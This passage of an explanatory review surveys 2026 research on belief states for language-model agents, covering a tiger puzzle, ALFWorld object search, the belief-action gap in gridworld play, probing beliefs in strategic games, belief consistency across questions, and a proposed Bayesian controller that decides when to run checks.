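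An agent that applied the rule perfectly would find the treasure in 97% of games, after an average of 1.7 listens. GPT-4o came close to this in the main run but not in the second, which reused 25 of the main run's random seeds. A seed fixes the tiger's position and the errors in the sounds. GPT-4o lost two games in the whole main run and four in the second, so at least two of the reused seeds must have led to different results. The model evidently didn't always act the same way on the same belief.

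The last row of the table is the best evidence that the belief influenced the model. In that test, the code ignored every sound and left the belief at 0.5, where listening is always the better choice. The model followed this belief, listening until time ran out in 23 of the 25 games, and did far worse than a model with no state.

A second task shows that a calculated belief can also be inaccurate. The agent attacks a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened. It gains 20 points for a successful attack, loses 5 for a failed one, and loses 0.5 for each scan, which may be wrong. The average return was −2.80 with the engine, 7.87 with the plain-language tracker and −5.40 with only the latest scan, but the results varied too much to rank the three. The engine's beliefs had a higher error than the tracker's on a standard measure (0.908 against 0.779).

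One likely reason is that the engine's formulas use only scans as evidence. A failed attack suggests that a machine is hardened, but the engine doesn't change that machine's probability. The published averages imply roughly 19 attacks per game on only six machines, so most attacks must have been repeats.

The paper's abstract describes six baselines, ten ablations and a replication on an open-weight model, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the baselines and three of the ablations, and did not run the replication. They skipped the most relevant ablation, which shows the model the recent log alongside the belief, so there is no evidence that hiding the log helps. They also skipped the two classical planning programs, which choose actions without a language model. In the tiger puzzle, a few lines of code could apply the 90% rule every time.

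### Asking where the egg is

The engine puts its belief in every prompt, whereas *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent ask for it. One of the paper's test environments is ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. The agent can see the names of all the cupboards and drawers, but it has to go to them to learn what is inside.

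A program outside the model keeps a probability for each place where the target object could be. At the start, it treats every place where the game's rules allow the object to appear as equally likely, so with seven such places, each starts at about 0.14. If the agent searches one and finds nothing, that place drops to zero and the other six rise to about 0.17. The agent can ask the program for a ranked list of places with their probabilities as often as it likes without using up a move.

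Kumar and colleagues wrote these programs by hand because they wanted to know whether an accurate belief helps before working out how an agent could learn one. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the games ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI. In ScienceWorld the agent carries out school science experiments, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid and sees only what is in front of it. Some agents could ask about the belief, some had a separate program that rejected impossible actions, and some had both.

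Agents with both aids outperformed the same agents without them in every case. The belief helped least where the model already did well. Sonnet could complete most tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld unaided and became only slightly faster, but its results in BabyAI improved substantially.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from having a reliable record of places already searched. They gave Llama and Qwen a version that recorded everything the agent had seen but gave no probabilities for unseen objects. The full belief state was consistently better, but it also included the game's placement rules, which the record did not. In one task, Sonnet had to find and heat an egg that was in the garbage can. Without the belief state, it ran out of moves after searching places that included several where the game never puts eggs. With the belief state, it received a list of permitted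 places, tried the more sensible ones first, and then found the egg. This shows the value of inside information about the game at least as much as the value of representing uncertainty.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether agents use the probabilities. Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that some places were much more likely than others to hold the object. With seven permitted places, the most likely would hold it about 46% of the time and the least likely about 4%. Searching in order of probability would take 2.4 attempts on average, compared with 4 in random order. One group of agents received the ranked list with its probabilities, and another received the same places in random order without numbers. Both groups completed about the same share of tasks, but the group given probabilities finished them sooner.

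Since only the displayed belief differed, it must have caused the faster searches. But the experiment removed the ranking along with the probabilities, so the agents may have just started at the top of the list. Listing the places in random order with their probabilities would show whether the agents used the numbers.

All these beliefs were accurate, so the experiments can't show what an agent does when its belief is wrong. Agents also have to choose to ask for the information. Kumar and colleagues cite Qian and colleagues (2026), whose agents had a perfect simulator of their surroundings but often failed to consult it or misused the results.

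### Walking into a wall the model can describe

Better information helps a model only if it affects what the model does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, sees a complete map of a nine-by-nine grid and has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it reasons in writing, then moves up, down, left or right. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

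In three of those decisions, the model moved into a wall. When Okcu and colleagues asked it about the same map separately, it correctly answered each time that the direction was blocked. These are only three cases, chosen because the move had failed. The question also directed the model's attention to the wall, so the answers don't prove that it had taken the wall into account when it moved.

For a broader measure, Okcu and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's position and progress from its internal activations. They treated the probes' output as the model's belief. They then estimated how much the model valued each position from the moves it made. The *belief-action gap* is

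R = (expected value of the best action under the belief) − (expected value of the chosen action)

If moving up was worth 2.0 on average under the decoded belief and the model moved left, which was worth 1.5, the gap would be 0.5.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes identified the model's exact cell less often after reasoning, in 13.1% of unfamiliar states compared with 34.8% before. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning can make actions more consistent with a belief without making the belief more precise.

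The drop in the gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the values are estimated from the same kind of moves that the gap is used to evaluate. The estimates predicted 29.2% of new moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Moves automatically look more consistent with estimates that fit them better, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the measurement.

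Okcu and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by interrupting the model's reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose a move. On average, its preferred move settled about halfway through the reasoning text. At many of these points, they also asked it six questions about the current map. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with any of the six answers changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases it answered all six questions correctly both before and after. Most changes of move therefore did not come from a changed view of the basic facts.

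Finally, they ran intervention experiments. In one, they combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave the move from that reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on that map only 13% to 17%. In another, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when its original preference was below 70%, and still switched in 62.5% of cases when the preference was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

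Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers pushed the activations towards a chosen move at a place where a probe could detect how firmly the model had decided. This produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a push in a random direction. Even replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked only 20.8% of the time.

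This is partly encouraging for a hybrid agent, because its state usually reaches the model as text. But the sentence in the experiment named a move, while a belief state gives only facts or probabilities, from which the model must work out the move. The model also writes its own reasoning after reading the state. The borrowed-reasoning experiment suggests that if this reasoning goes wrong, the model will tend to follow it even when the correct map is still in the prompt.

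### The same belief, inside the model and in the prompt

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests whether writing a belief in the prompt makes a model act on it. The experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three kinds of game. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the points depend on both choices. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from past rounds.

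A probe read this probability from the model's activations just before the model chose. Sobotka and colleagues then calculated the best reply to the decoded belief, which would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement, so its activations contained almost all the information needed for good play.

The comparison behind the 95% uses the probabilities that a model gives to A and B, so a model that gives the better action a 90% probability still earns slightly less than the best reply. The 95% therefore doesn't mean that the models usually chose the wrong letter. The gap to the best reply remains when the model always takes its preferred action. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between choosing at random and playing optimally, which is a more informative figure.

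Some of that shortfall is unrelated to beliefs. When payoffs are drawn at random, as here, about half of all games have one action that is better whatever the opponent does, and a model can find it just by comparing the payoffs. The models also favoured the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply, but gave B much less when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter rather than the order of the options.

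Sobotka and colleagues then wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and reduced the preference for A in the example they show. But it had no consistent effect on the points earned, which were sometimes higher with the written belief and sometimes lower.

A symbolic state can therefore influence a model strongly without improving its decisions. The tiger puzzle may differ because the belief there contained information the model didn't have. Here the prompt only repeated what the model had already inferred, and the hard part was turning that belief into a choice. The prompt also told the models to answer with a single letter, which left no room to calculate. More capable models may need less help turning beliefs into choices. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions, though it reopened with three.

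The same study gives a better reason for keeping the belief outside the model. In four of five tests, the probes recovered hidden facts more accurately than the models could state them, so asking a model for its belief can lose information. The models' internal beliefs also became less responsive to new evidence as games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' theorem requires, and by round 10 of the repeated games the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value. An external program that applies the theorem avoids this decline because it gives the tenth observation the same weight as the first.

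### Predicting many answers from one belief

Stronger models may act much more consistently on their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result.

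Models had to give a probability for some questions and a decision for others. The decision questions expressed the same probability threshold in different ways. A model might have to act if the probability was above 33%, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to accept a bet at odds of 2 to 1. A model with a stable belief should make the same decision in each case.

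Smolin and Wilder assumed that all of a model's answers about a case reflected a single number between 0 and 1. They estimated this number from one group of answers, such as the stated probabilities, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the strongest models, the method still worked well on a question format and a subject it had not been fitted to.

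This suggests that a capable model can apply a stated decision rule fairly reliably, at least to a single yes-or-no question. The gap that Sobotka and colleagues found in models answering with one letter may not be a lasting feature of language models.

However, the number that predicts these answers is the model's *own* belief, which Smolin and Wilder infer from its behaviour. A model could act consistently with that belief and still disregard one supplied from outside. As with mastery and test results, a good prediction also doesn't show which of the two causes the other. A test for hybrid agents would supply a probability that differs from the model's own estimate, then see which better predicts its decision. For example, if the model's estimate were 30% and the external state gave 70%, under a rule to act above 50% the model would act only if it followed the external state.

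### Letting a controller choose

The other option is to take the choice away from the model. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue that a separate Bayesian controller should decide what an agent does next. The language model still writes code, searches for information or checks results, but the controller treats the model's output as evidence. As with the sampler for simulated students, the model can't override the decision.

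The controller keeps a belief about something that matters to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It also needs a value for each outcome and a cost for each action. It then calls another tool only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost.

Suppose releasing good code earns 10 points, releasing bad code loses 40, and holding the code back earns 0. If the code has an 80% chance of being good, releasing it earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 points on average. Suppose also that running a check that is right 90% of the time takes away 1 point. The code has a 74% chance of passing, and a pass would raise the chance that it is good to 97%. Releasing the code only after a pass earns about 6.4 points on average, or 5.4 after subtracting the point for the check, so the controller should run the check. But if the code already had a 99% chance of being good, that chance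 would still be about 92% after a failed check. Releasing the code would still be the best choice, so the check would lose a point without changing the decision.

Papamarkou and colleagues prefer a controller with its own belief to making the language model itself Bayesian, which they consider too computationally demanding and conceptually difficult for now. They also warn against using the model's word probabilities as a belief. A model can give the next word a probability close to one while the fact that matters is still in doubt, or split the probability between two phrasings of an answer that is not in doubt. A controller with its own belief could also replace a growing log with a short summary and learn from feedback how much users mind different kinds of mistake.

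The first difficulty is building the controller. Someone has to decide which uncertain facts to track, how likely each one is at the start, and how strongly each kind of message should count as evidence. The rules of the tiger puzzle give the 85% figure, but a language model's remark that some code "looks safe" comes with no such figure. If the designer chooses a wrong one, later decisions will be worse even if the controller follows its belief state exactly.

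Repeated evidence causes another problem. If a second check also passes and its errors are independent of the first check's errors, the chance that the code is good rises from 97% to 99.7%. If the same model did both checks and would make the same mistake twice, the chance should stay near 97%. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest comparing the controller's probabilities with actual outcomes, giving less weight to evidence that may overlap, and passing the decision to a person when the belief is fragile.

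Papamarkou and colleagues also discuss the case against their proposal. Language models already coordinate tools through prompts and written workflows, often successfully, and there is little evidence that lacking explicit probabilities limits them. Other methods can handle uncertainty without a full belief state, for example by learning from trial and error or by preparing for the worst case. The researchers reply that explicit beliefs become more useful as tasks get longer, mistakes get more serious and agents have more tools to choose from. That is plausible, but their examples are design sketches, and they report no experiment in which a Bayesian controller outperforms a well-prompted model.

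Smolin and Wilder's results somewhat weaken the case for a controller, since a model that applies decision rules reliably has less need of one. A controller also has to list its options, which is easy when the choice is to release the code, check it again or ask a person, but much harder when the next action could be any edit to a large program. So in practice the model would still make many of the decisions within each step.
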